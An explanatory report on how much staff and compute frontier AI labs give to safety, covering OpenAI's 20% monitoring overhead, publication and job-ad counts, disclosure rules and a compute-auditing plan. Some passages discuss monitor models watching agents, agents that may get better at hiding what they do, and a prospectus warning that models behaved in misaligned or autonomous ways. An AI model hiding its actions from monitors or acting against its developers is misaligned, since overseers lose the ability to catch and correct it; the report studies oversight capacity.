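OpenAI's figure comes from an August 18, 2026 blog post about its response to the Hugging Face attack and to early tests of Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI said it was running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

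Monitoring uses compute because a second model has to read what the first one is doing. If an agent uses 100 chip-hours to complete a task, checking its actions uses about 20 more. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it ran, monitoring would take about a sixth of the total (20 out of 120 chip-hours). OpenAI's description suggests it monitors only part of its work this way.

Constantin doesn't report how large that part is. OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the extra compute. It would hardly need to promise this if the system covered only internal experiments, so the system may also cover some customer use of the most capable models. The table shows how much the answer depends on coverage, for a hypothetical lab that used 100 units of compute before adding the monitoring.

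| Share of work monitored | Extra compute | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 unit | 1% |
| 25% | 5 units | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10 units | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20 units | 16.7% |

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% are not comparable because they measure different things. Anthropic divided the compute used for safety research by all research compute. OpenAI divided the cost of monitoring by the cost of the work it monitors, and left out safety research. The 20% therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI gives safety research a larger or smaller share of its compute than Anthropic does.

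A higher overhead isn't necessarily better, either. If OpenAI trained a smaller monitor that caught the same bad behaviour, the overhead might drop to 5%, and its models would be just as safe. If agents became better at hiding what they do, OpenAI might need a larger monitor just to catch as much as before. A monitor has to run each time an agent acts, but the results of research can last. For example, a method that makes models less likely to attack other companies' computers may be useful for every later model.

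Still, the 20% is evidence that OpenAI is giving up resources for safety. Chips that monitor agents can't serve customers or train models, and OpenAI says it is paying for them itself. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. During the pause, it made its research systems more secure and had people attack them to find weaknesses.

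A pause like this can raise a lab's safety share without any additional safety research. Consider again a lab that uses 60 of its 1,000 research chip-hours for safety. If it stops 300 chip-hours of capability training and leaves those chips idle, its safety share rises from 6% to 8.6%. OpenAI also ran smaller training jobs to test its safeguards while the large run was paused. Those jobs are safety work if their purpose is to test the safeguards, but they could also teach the company something about training its next model. If OpenAI publishes a safety share, it should show the pauses separately.

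### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI's estimates for the other three large labs don't include a safety share, and these labs may not resemble Anthropic. At the end of 2025, 3% of SpaceXAI's compute was about 18,000 H100-equivalents. Its safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of that year, so a 3% share would have given each of them at least 6,000. That is hard to believe, and the true share was probably far lower.

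At DeepMind and Meta, safety's share would also depend on whether the total is the lab's compute or its parent company's. Suppose DeepMind's safety researchers used 30,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would be 1.9% of DeepMind's compute but 0.9% of Google's. Epoch is also unsure how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business, and it doesn't define where frontier AI ends and other uses, such as generating images and video, begin. DeepMind would have to decide which uses to count before it published a safety share. If it left image generators out of the total, it would also have to leave out the work of stopping people from making fake nude pictures with them.

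### What has changed since July

Globes reports that Anthropic has promised to keep publishing its measurements. EconoTimes was still quoting the July estimate in late October, but the company has changed so much since July that the estimate may be out of date.

The best evidence of this is an amended filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The company disclosed that the value of its own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That is equivalent to doubling every month for eight months. If the growth was steady, internal use roughly quadrupled between the sample week in July and the middle of September. Value at list prices doesn't measure chip-hours directly, since a newer model can cost more per answer, but such a large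 increase must have taken a good deal of compute.

This could have raised or lowered the safety share, depending on what the agents were doing. Anthropic said in the filing that it increasingly uses Claude to run experiments and produce training data, which is mostly capability research, but also to automate evaluations and safety audits. If safety still takes 12% of AI-led research, and AI-led research is a growing part of the total, the overall safety share should rise above 6%. But the 12% could have fallen if most of the new agents worked on the next model. Rai's article doesn't give a safety share.

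METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported on November 6. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. If that analysis included a second compute measurement made by the same rules as July's, it would show whether safety's share of compute is growing or shrinking, even if those rules are imperfect.

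## What do published papers and job advertisements reveal?

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are the companies' own figures, and outsiders can't repeat the calculations. But anyone can count a lab's published papers and job advertisements. Papers give a rough idea of the research a lab has finished, and advertisements show what staff it wants next. Both counts can mislead, because labs choose what to publish and how to word their advertisements.

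### Safety's share of published research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included papers that a lab had put on its website or whose first author worked at one of the labs. This early count is now mostly of historical interest.

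Of these papers, 31 were about using human feedback to train models, 19 about interpretability, ten about making models reliable on unusual inputs and nine about testing for dangerous abilities. None was about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI now both use models to monitor their own agents, so the absence of papers on this topic is a poor guide to what the labs do today.

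Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers but not the labs' other papers, so their count can't be used to calculate the share of published research that is about safety. The boundary between safety and product work is also blurred in their largest topic, training with human feedback, which accounts for 31 of the papers. This training began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. A rule that excluded such dual-purpose work could remove most of those 31 papers.

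In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers and divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of ten authors got a fifth of a paper. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This category was broad and included policy research and anything meant to make models more reliable, before or after release.

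The 16% mostly reflects Google's papers. When credit for each paper is divided among its authors, Google and DeepMind together produced 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers and Microsoft produced 369. OpenAI produced 64 and Anthropic 62, about 8% between them, so the combined figure would have changed by no more than about eight percentage points even if all of their papers, or none, had been about safety.

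The same data are more informative about which risks the companies study. Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias now came from universities. A keyword search suggested that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the companies' neglect of these areas, and a company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its chatbot is addictive, but universities neglected them too.

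A newer analysis, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026), tries to separate the labs. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023. He used Google's Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

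| Lab | What Finke collected | Trend in the safety share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts, 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers, 2023–2025 | Rising slightly |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts, 2021–2025 | Falling clearly |

Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was mostly a product of 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI. The titles of 145 blog posts are limited evidence for these conclusions. In the LessWrong version, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke added that the labs' margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

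Readers there found a more serious problem. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program didn't search. One reader used Claude to list 15 examples and said there were many others. If half of the 86 posts were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50% to 57%. Several date from 2025, including one on a joint evaluation with OpenAI, so omitting them lowers the end of Anthropic's curve the most. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

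Finke recognised that the falling share could also have an innocent cause. Once Anthropic had products such as Claude Code to write about, safety's share of its posts could fall even if it was publishing more safety work than before.

### Why papers are a poor guide to research

Labs have good commercial reasons to publish safety work, which improves their reputation, and to keep capability work secret, since publishing it would help their competitors. One reader of the LessWrong version argued that Finke's question can't be answered from public data because the labs publish so little of their work on frontier models. Finke had expected successful results to appear about six months late, but the reader replied that labs rarely share them at all.

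The size of the error depends on how much more often a lab publishes its safety work than its other work. Suppose a lab publishes 16 safety papers and 84 others, and publishes safety projects at twice the rate of other projects. The 16 safety papers then represent as much work as eight of the others, so the real safety share is 8 out of 92, or about 9%, rather than 16%. The table applies other assumed rates to the same 100 papers.

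| How often the lab publishes safety work, compared with other work | Real safety share of projects |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 28% |
| Equally often | 16% |
| Twice as often | 9% |
| Three times as often | 6% |
| Five times as often | 4% |

None of these studies measured the publication rate. A change in that rate can also make a lab's focus appear to shift when it hasn't. If the lab in the example stopped publishing half of its other work, its published safety share would rise from 16% to 28%, even if its researchers' work had not changed.

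The slight rise in DeepMind's safety share in Finke's analysis might reflect secrecy about its other research. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a Financial Times report that it was holding back research to keep its competitive edge. However, safety researchers at DeepMind told Finke that they found it harder than researchers elsewhere to get permission to publish. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to Gemini, which lowers its safety share.

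Some safety work stays unpublished for better reasons. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper explaining how a lab blocks attacks could help the attackers. Other papers have national security implications, and sometimes researchers don't want to go to the trouble of writing one. Counts of published papers are most likely to miss safeguards work. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their collection on moderating or filtering model outputs.

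They also excluded system cards, such as the safety reports that David Robinson oversaw for 12 OpenAI launches, so their figures would include none of that work.

What counts as a paper can also change the result. In the LessWrong discussion *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader estimated that the 2024 study had missed about half of DeepMind's work on interpretability. One of the study's authors replied that the missing papers didn't have the right keywords in their titles and weren't linked from DeepMind's website. The study did include Anthropic's short updates on its interpretability research, because Anthropic's website called them papers. A lab that calls its short updates papers can therefore look more productive than one that saves small results for a long article.

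The 16% figure probably overstates how much of the companies' generative AI research was about safety, because they have stronger reasons to hide capability work than safety work. It is a much worse measure of safety work as a whole, since much of that work never becomes a paper.

### What jobs do the labs advertise?

Denain and Hutcheson classified the openings on the labs' careers pages in early March 2026. A large share were in sales, while research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip designers were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research.

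They didn't give a share for safety or for engineering as a whole. The only count of safety openings comes from a weaker source, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous website that collected advertisements in May 2026 and doesn't explain how it classified them. It counted 18 openings at Anthropic in "safety and alignment" and 48 in "trust and safety". The percentages for May in this table are calculated from the website's counts and the totals they imply, about 430 openings at Anthropic and 670 at OpenAI.

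| Type of opening | Anthropic | OpenAI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 31% | 28% | March 2026 |
| Sales and related work | 30% | 29% | May 2026 |
| Research | 12% | 7% | March 2026 |
| Trust and safety | 11% | 9% | May 2026 |
| Safety and alignment | 4% | Not given | May 2026 |
| Chips and model infrastructure | Not given | 19% | May 2026 |

The two counts agree closely on sales, which is some reason to trust the website's arithmetic, but its safety categories remain unverified. "Trust and safety" usually means dealing with fraud, abuse and harmful content, and many companies that don't train AI models hire for it.

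Safety jobs made up 4% or 15% of Anthropic's hiring in May, depending on whether trust and safety counts. The website adds 25 legal and compliance jobs to reach 21%, and describes the whole group as a requirement for selling to large companies and governments. It groups safety jobs with compliance at Anthropic but with research at DeepMind, where it adds six safety and alignment jobs to 20 research jobs and concludes that 39% of hiring is research.

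The figures in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* differ even more from Denain and Hutcheson's. This undated newsletter analysis put sales at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and found only seven research openings at OpenAI. Timing may explain some of the difference, but the newsletter also used different categories. It reported that Anthropic had the most openings in safety, a category that excludes alignment research, and that OpenAI's safety openings were for traditional computer security.

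### Why advertisements are a poor guide to staff

Job advertisements don't show whom a lab already employs, which is what Olson wanted to find out when she commissioned the Glass.ai count. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 200 of them in safety, and advertises 500 jobs, 50 of them in safety. Safety makes up 10% of the openings, but if the lab hires one person for each job and nobody leaves, safety's share of the staff rises only from 4% to about 4.5%.

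Job advertisements can overstate a team's growth because some are for replacements. If OpenAI had wanted to replace the 14 or so AGI safety researchers who Kokotajlo thought had left by August 2024, it might have posted 14 advertisements just to return the team to its earlier size. Advertisements can also understate growth when a lab fills jobs by transferring staff. Anthropic didn't need to advertise the jobs it gave to its 150 or so transferred product engineers.

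One advertisement can also lead to several hires or none. Denain and Hutcheson note that a "Research Engineer" listing might produce one hire or ten. Anthropic's safeguards advertisements are much more specific. The company told Axios that it names the exact harm in the title to find the right candidate. A lab probably needs only one or two analysts of radiological harms, but it may hire a whole team through a single general listing. If so, counting each advertisement once would make safety look like a larger share of hiring than it is.

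Hard-to-fill jobs cause a similar error. Suppose that each month a lab posts ten safety advertisements, which stay up for two months, and 20 capability advertisements, which stay up for one. On any given day, its careers page shows 20 of each, so safety looks like half of the lab's hiring, though only a third of the advertisements it posts are for safety jobs. This could easily happen, because few specialists in biological weapons can also write code.

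Epoch AI's daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, updated to November 25, 2026, could largely remove this last error. An analyst can use it to count each advertisement once, on the day it first appears, instead of counting only those listed on a single day. The analyst would still have to read the descriptions to decide which jobs were in safety, and publish the rule used to classify them.

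### Following one lab over time

Published papers and job advertisements are better for tracking one lab over time than for ranking several. If Anthropic has always put its alignment research on a separate blog, a count that leaves out the blog will be too low every year but may still show the right trend. A comparison between Anthropic and DeepMind would also be affected by all the differences between a blog and an index of scientific papers.

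The trend is reliable only if the lab's habits stay roughly the same, and sometimes two records conflict. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that lists jobs it thinks could reduce the largest risks. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at DeepMind. DeepMind's papers and advertisements both suggested growth in safety work, but at OpenAI the safety share of publications was rising while safety openings were declining.

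OpenAI might have filled its safety teams and stopped advertising. Or it might have cut back on hiring while still publishing the results of earlier projects, since a paper can take a year or more to finish. The 80,000 Hours figures also depend on which jobs its staff judge worth listing, and the staff may have become stricter about OpenAI.

Counts of particular jobs could answer narrower questions. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. The archive could show whether OpenAI kept advertising for specialists in biology, cybersecurity and self-improving AI after July 2026, and whether the job descriptions still included judging if a model was safe to release. That wouldn't settle the disagreement, but if those advertisements stopped while the company was still hiring hundreds of people for other jobs, OpenAI's claim that the work continues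 as before would be harder to believe.

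## Why can outsiders not check the figures?

Outsiders have to rely on papers and job advertisements because the labs do not release the records that would show how they divide staff and compute. The labs have both good and bad reasons for withholding them. No law yet requires a lab to publish how many people work on safety or how much compute those people get, and Anthropic's long prospectus for its stock market listing gives neither figure.

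### Elastic categories

The loose definitions that make embedded safety work hard to count also let a lab raise its safety share without hiring or moving anyone. A lab of 5,300 employees might have 150 safety researchers and a separate team of 250 that trains finished models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Its safety share is 2.8% if it counts only the researchers, but 7.5% if it renames the other team "model behaviour and safety" and counts that too. The higher figure is defensible because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work.

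An outsider who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether the difference comes from the new name or from a big hiring campaign. Even someone with all the lab's records would struggle to show that 7.5% is false unless the lab had written down its definition beforehand. Sam Altman's broader reading of OpenAI's compute promise raised the same problem.

Labs could, with little effort, keep their figures comparable from year to year even when their definitions change. When a company changes an accounting method, it normally recalculates earlier years so that investors can compare them. A lab that broadened its definition of safety could likewise publish the previous year's safety share under both the old and new definitions. Readers might still dislike the new definition, but they would know whether the lab was doing more safety work.

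### Private records

A lab's personnel system lists each employee's role, team and manager. Its scheduler, the software that assigns computing jobs to chips, can record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. With both sets of records and some knowledge of what each team does, an analyst could calculate the share of staff and compute that goes to safety under almost any definition of safety work.

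Outsiders can estimate a lab's total compute, as Epoch AI does, but not how the lab splits it, because safety work has no separate data centre to measure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Sharing lets one team use chips that another leaves idle, but finding safety's share then requires adding up individual jobs, and only the lab has the list of them.

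### Commercial secrets

A detailed compute breakdown would help a lab's rivals. If a lab reported every month how much compute it used for large training runs, competitors who saw a sudden jump would expect a new model. If it moved compute steadily from one training method to another, they could guess which method worked better without running the experiments themselves. Labs do study each other this way. For example, the 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic's computing capacity comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors.

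A rival learns much less from a safety share. It can't tell from Anthropic's 6% what the company did with the other 94% of its research compute. The lab only has to be careful about what it publishes alongside the percentage. If it says that safety used 50 million chip-hours, or 5% of research compute, anyone can work out that research used a billion. It could avoid this by publishing only the percentage, or by waiting a year.

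Anthropic has already published numbers that would interest a competitor more than its split between safety, ethics and product work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* lists Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to its three main cloud suppliers: $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. These commitments give a rival some idea of how much capacity Anthropic expects to need in the next decade.

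Commercial secrecy is a good reason to keep the job records private, but a poor reason to withhold a yearly percentage and an even worse one to withhold the number of safety staff. Competitors who want to hire those people need their names, and many of the names are already on published papers.

### Reputation and selective reporting

A well-known argument holds that companies with good figures will publish them, and that people will infer that the silent companies have bad ones. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of it in 1981. If four labs devote 10%, 6%, 4% and 1% of their resources to safety and none of them publishes its share, people assume that each is about average, at 5.25%. The first two labs would look better if they published, so they do. People now assume that the two silent labs average 2.5%, which gives the lab at 4% a reason to publish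 as well. Only the lab at 1% stays silent, and people can guess that its share is low.

The argument assumes that a lab can stay silent but can't exaggerate, yet frontier labs can easily exaggerate because each chooses its own definition of safety work. The lab at 1% can use a broad definition and announce 10%. A more careful lab that reports 6% under a strict definition then looks worse than the lab that does the least, so it may say nothing or loosen its definition. The labs' refusal to give figures to Bloomberg is therefore weaker evidence of a low safety share than it would be if they all counted the same way.

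A lab also has reason to talk about safety differently to different audiences. A large safety effort appeals to the public, regulators and many of the researchers it wants to hire, but investors may worry about the cost. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Anthropic's yearly revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its spending on compute. Investors who know this may be unhappy if many chips are used for work no customer pays for.

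Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company did adjust its message for investors. He thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible while still claiming a big mission. This is one reader's interpretation, and lawyers also tend to remove anything from a prospectus that sounds like a promise, since disappointed investors might sue over it. But if he is right, a lab might overstate its safety effort in a blog post and understate it in a prospectus, so one can't assume that labs always exaggerate.

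### What insiders risk

An employee would need to know both the amount of safety work and the total to correct a misleading safety share. A safety researcher usually has a rough idea of how many chips their own team gets, as the Superalignment researchers at OpenAI did, but may not know how many the whole company has. Someone in finance may know the total but not which jobs were for safety. The few people who know both are likely to be senior and may have approved the figure.

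Employees can also risk their jobs and shares by speaking up. OpenAI used to make departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and in October 2026 it fired three safety employees in a dispute over sensitive information. Ordinary pay can also discourage people from speaking, even without such an agreement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 employees, an average of about $415,000 each in six months, though some will have received far more than others. Technology companies usually hand over such shares in stages, so an employee who is fired can lose those not yet received.

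Whistleblower laws offer only limited help. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. An employee who reveals that safety gets 1% of compute is probably reporting neither. If the lab had told investors the figure was 6%, the employee could report a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. Those rules give much less protection to an employee who goes to a newspaper instead.

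### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on October 26, is a good test of how much a lab will disclose under legal pressure. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors what they need to know, and they can sue if it gets something important wrong. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, lists 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. A number in such a document deserves more trust than one in a blog post, even though the 2026 accounts are still unaudited.

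Anthropic describes its business in detail. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. More than 1,900 of them brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million. The company also explains that it lost money in the third quarter partly because it had rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute it books years ahead.

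Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint. To produce that figure, it had to decide what counts as a violation, classify customers who had good reason to hide what they were doing, and publish a range because it wasn't sure. It could estimate the size of its safety staff in the same way, and much more easily, because it knows who they are.

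As far as published accounts of the filing show, Anthropic gives no such estimate, and safety has no cost line of its own.

| Subject | What Anthropic discloses | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 5,300 in total | How many work in research, safety, products and sales |
| Research spending | One line for research and development | The part spent on safety research |
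| Compute spending | $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers | The division of the rest among training, safety research, other research and internal use |
| Safety | Descriptions of the risks and of how the company governs itself | A number of staff or an amount of money |

The headcount at least makes the outside estimates easier to interpret. The 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March would be 2.2% of 5,300 employees, and the "hundreds" that Anthropic claimed in July, meaning at least 200, would be at least 3.8%. The company was growing quickly, so 119 was probably a somewhat larger share of its staff in March.

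Safety costs are hard to find in the accounts partly because they are probably split among several categories. Tom's Hardware describes three main costs: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably belongs to research and development, but Anthropic may well book the classifiers that check customers' conversations as a cost of serving customers. Outsiders can see neither amount and can say only that safety research cost less than research as a whole.

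The prospectus does help convert safety research's 6% of Anthropic's research compute into a share of all its compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took 27%, and free access to Claude took at most the remaining 7%. If free access had cost nothing, the research share would have been 73%. Safety research would therefore have taken 4.0% to 4.4% of all compute, worth about $360 million to $390 million over the six months. Assuming an even split between research and customers would have given 3%.

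This method is better than assuming an even split, but still rough. It applies a percentage from one week in July to the six months before. It also assumes Anthropic counted its staff's everyday use of Claude as research compute when calculating the 6%, which isn't clear.

Outsiders can't check even the split between research and serving customers, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the shared compute. If it moved 5% of the bill, or about $450 million, from research to serving customers, the share of revenue left after serving costs would fall from 85% to about 83%. Investors care about that number, so any company in this position has a reason to book doubtful cases as research. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so, but a reader of the accounts couldn't tell.

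The revenue Anthropic gives up by using chips for safety research could easily be large enough for investors to care about. The company says customers want more compute than it has, so chips used for safety research can't also earn money from customers. In the first half of 2026, it took in nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. At that rate, $360 million of safety compute could have earned about $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because the next customer may pay less than the average one and a sale requires more than chips.

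Investors also have a reason to want more safety work. In the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors, Anthropic warns that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. Rijo reports that in its November 2 amendment, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. But investors can't tell from the prospectus whether Anthropic spends $100 million or $1 billion a year on reducing the danger.

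US disclosure rules don't require a company to say how many of its staff work on safety, ethics or products. The SEC requires a company to give its number of employees, and to describe the measures it uses to manage its workforce if they are important to the business. Some companies voluntarily break that number down by function. Accounting rules also let a company report all research and development spending as a single line. A newer rule, which applies to annual reports for 2027 onwards, will make listed companies show how much of each main expense line is employee pay. Readers will then know what Anthropic pays its research staff as a group, but not what those people work on.

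Shareholders will have little power to demand more disclosure. Anthropic's seven founders will together control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If other investors proposed that the company publish each year what proportion of its staff and computing power goes to safety, the founders could vote the proposal down on their own.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has the unusual duty of weighing a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such companies to report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have served their purpose, with facts measured against standards the board has chosen. Anthropic's board could choose safety staff and safety compute as two of those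 standards, but the law would also allow it to choose vaguer ones.

### What AI laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with severe risks from frontier models, but none requires a lab to publish how many people work on safety or what share of its compute goes to safety.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to letting outsiders verify the figures. Labs that sign its safety and security chapter promise that their management will check whether the people responsible for severe risks have appropriate resources. These include money and information as well as staff and compute, the two that labs are reluctant to disclose. But the code sets no minimum, and each lab judges for itself what is appropriate. The lab must send the EU's AI Office a framework that describes who is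 responsible for what. The public may get a summary, from which the lab can remove sensitive commercial information.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act, the law behind the code, applies to every company that offers such models in the EU, whether or not it signed. The Act lets the Commission demand the information it needs to check compliance, which could include staff and compute records. The Commission could therefore find out whether a lab's safety team had enough chips, but officials would have to protect trade secrets, so the public would learn little more than it knows today.

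Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how their internal governance ensures that they follow it. They can redact trade secrets. A lab can meet these requirements by describing its procedures without disclosing how many people carry them out.

The California law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that invented a safety headcount might break that rule. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Because the rule doesn't penalize a lab for leaving figures out, a cautious lawyer might advise it to publish none.

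New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to resemble the California law, but it gives labs only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That office will be able to learn more about the labs than the public can, but the act doesn't require labs to say how they divide their staff or chips.

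### The two transparency indexes

Two groups outside government try to get the labs to disclose more by scoring them publicly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Some cover how a company divides compute among the teams that build its model and how it organises the staff who develop and release it. This is close to the information outsiders would need, but it covers one model rather than the whole company.

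The companies' average score for disclosure fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and the researchers listed training compute among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer most of the questions and stay in business. But IBM isn't competing to train the most capable models, so it has less to hide from the companies that are.

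The index awards a point for disclosure, whatever the number is. A lab that gave safety 1% of its compute and said so would score better on that indicator than one that gave it 20% and didn't disclose it. That is reasonable for an index of transparency, but it means a high score isn't evidence of a large safety effort.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to judge the companies' safety efforts directly. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The experts had no comparable figures for safety staff or compute, and they judged safety research largely by what each company had published, which puts a lab that keeps its safety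 work private at a disadvantage. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. A company could improve its grade by answering, but the institute had no access to internal records to check the answers against.

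## How could an auditor check a lab's figures?

An auditor could check how a lab divides its compute by examining the lab's own records of what every chip did. Dean and Larsen published a plan for this in November 2026. They designed it for a future in which labs have agreed to slow down by moving chips from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers, and must prove they have done so. The same records would also show what share of compute goes to safety, although they did not design the plan to measure that.

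### Logging the work

Under the plan, a lab keeps a database that accounts for all its compute. Each job's entry lists the person responsible, the type of chip, the dates and the number of chip-hours. A research job's entry also includes its code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer use, the lab records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether that text later goes into training. A monitoring job's entry links to the work it monitors.

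The links matter because agents now start many jobs by themselves. If a safety researcher's agent starts a large training run, the auditor can trace it back to the agent and ask what the run was for. The auditor can also compare linked entries and question mismatches, such as a monitor that used thousands of chip-hours to check one short conversation.

Dean and Larsen's sample log includes a 96,000-hour training job and a 12,400-hour job that runs evaluation code with reinforcement learning tasks. The first is plainly capability research. The second could be a test for dangerous behaviour or a check on whether the training is working, so the auditor would have to look at the code to find out which.

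The lab then converts all its chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion rates. The conversion can change the safety share a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 60,000 hours on H100s while everyone else uses 940,000 hours on Google's TPUv7, each of which counts as about 2.3 H100s. Safety has 6% of the chip-hours but only 2.7% of the computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got the company's oldest hardware, so a count of raw chip-hours would have made the team look better supplied than it was.

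### Sorting the work

AI models and people then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and training more capable models. Staff use of existing models also counts when it serves one of these purposes.

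This strict rule suits an agreement to slow down, because a lab under such an agreement would be tempted to call its capability research safety, and the rule makes that harder. But the rule would also leave a lot of real safety work out of the safety share. Training with human feedback, for example, would count entirely as capability.

The remainder includes ethics research as well as safety research. A study of whether a model prefers men's CVs to women's has little effect on capabilities, so it would count as "non-capabilities" research, along with work on interpretability. The plan has no separate category for ethics, so someone who wanted to know how much compute ethics staff get would have to add one.

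Dean and Larsen admit that their definition has many edge cases. They say the exact line isn't very important as long as a lab can't use its non-capabilities compute to make models much more capable. That is reasonable when capability research takes most of a lab's chips. The line matters much more for measuring a safety share of a few percent, because a handful of large borderline jobs could double it.

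### An invented lab

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a lab might publish. They made up the numbers, which are not any lab's real figures.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
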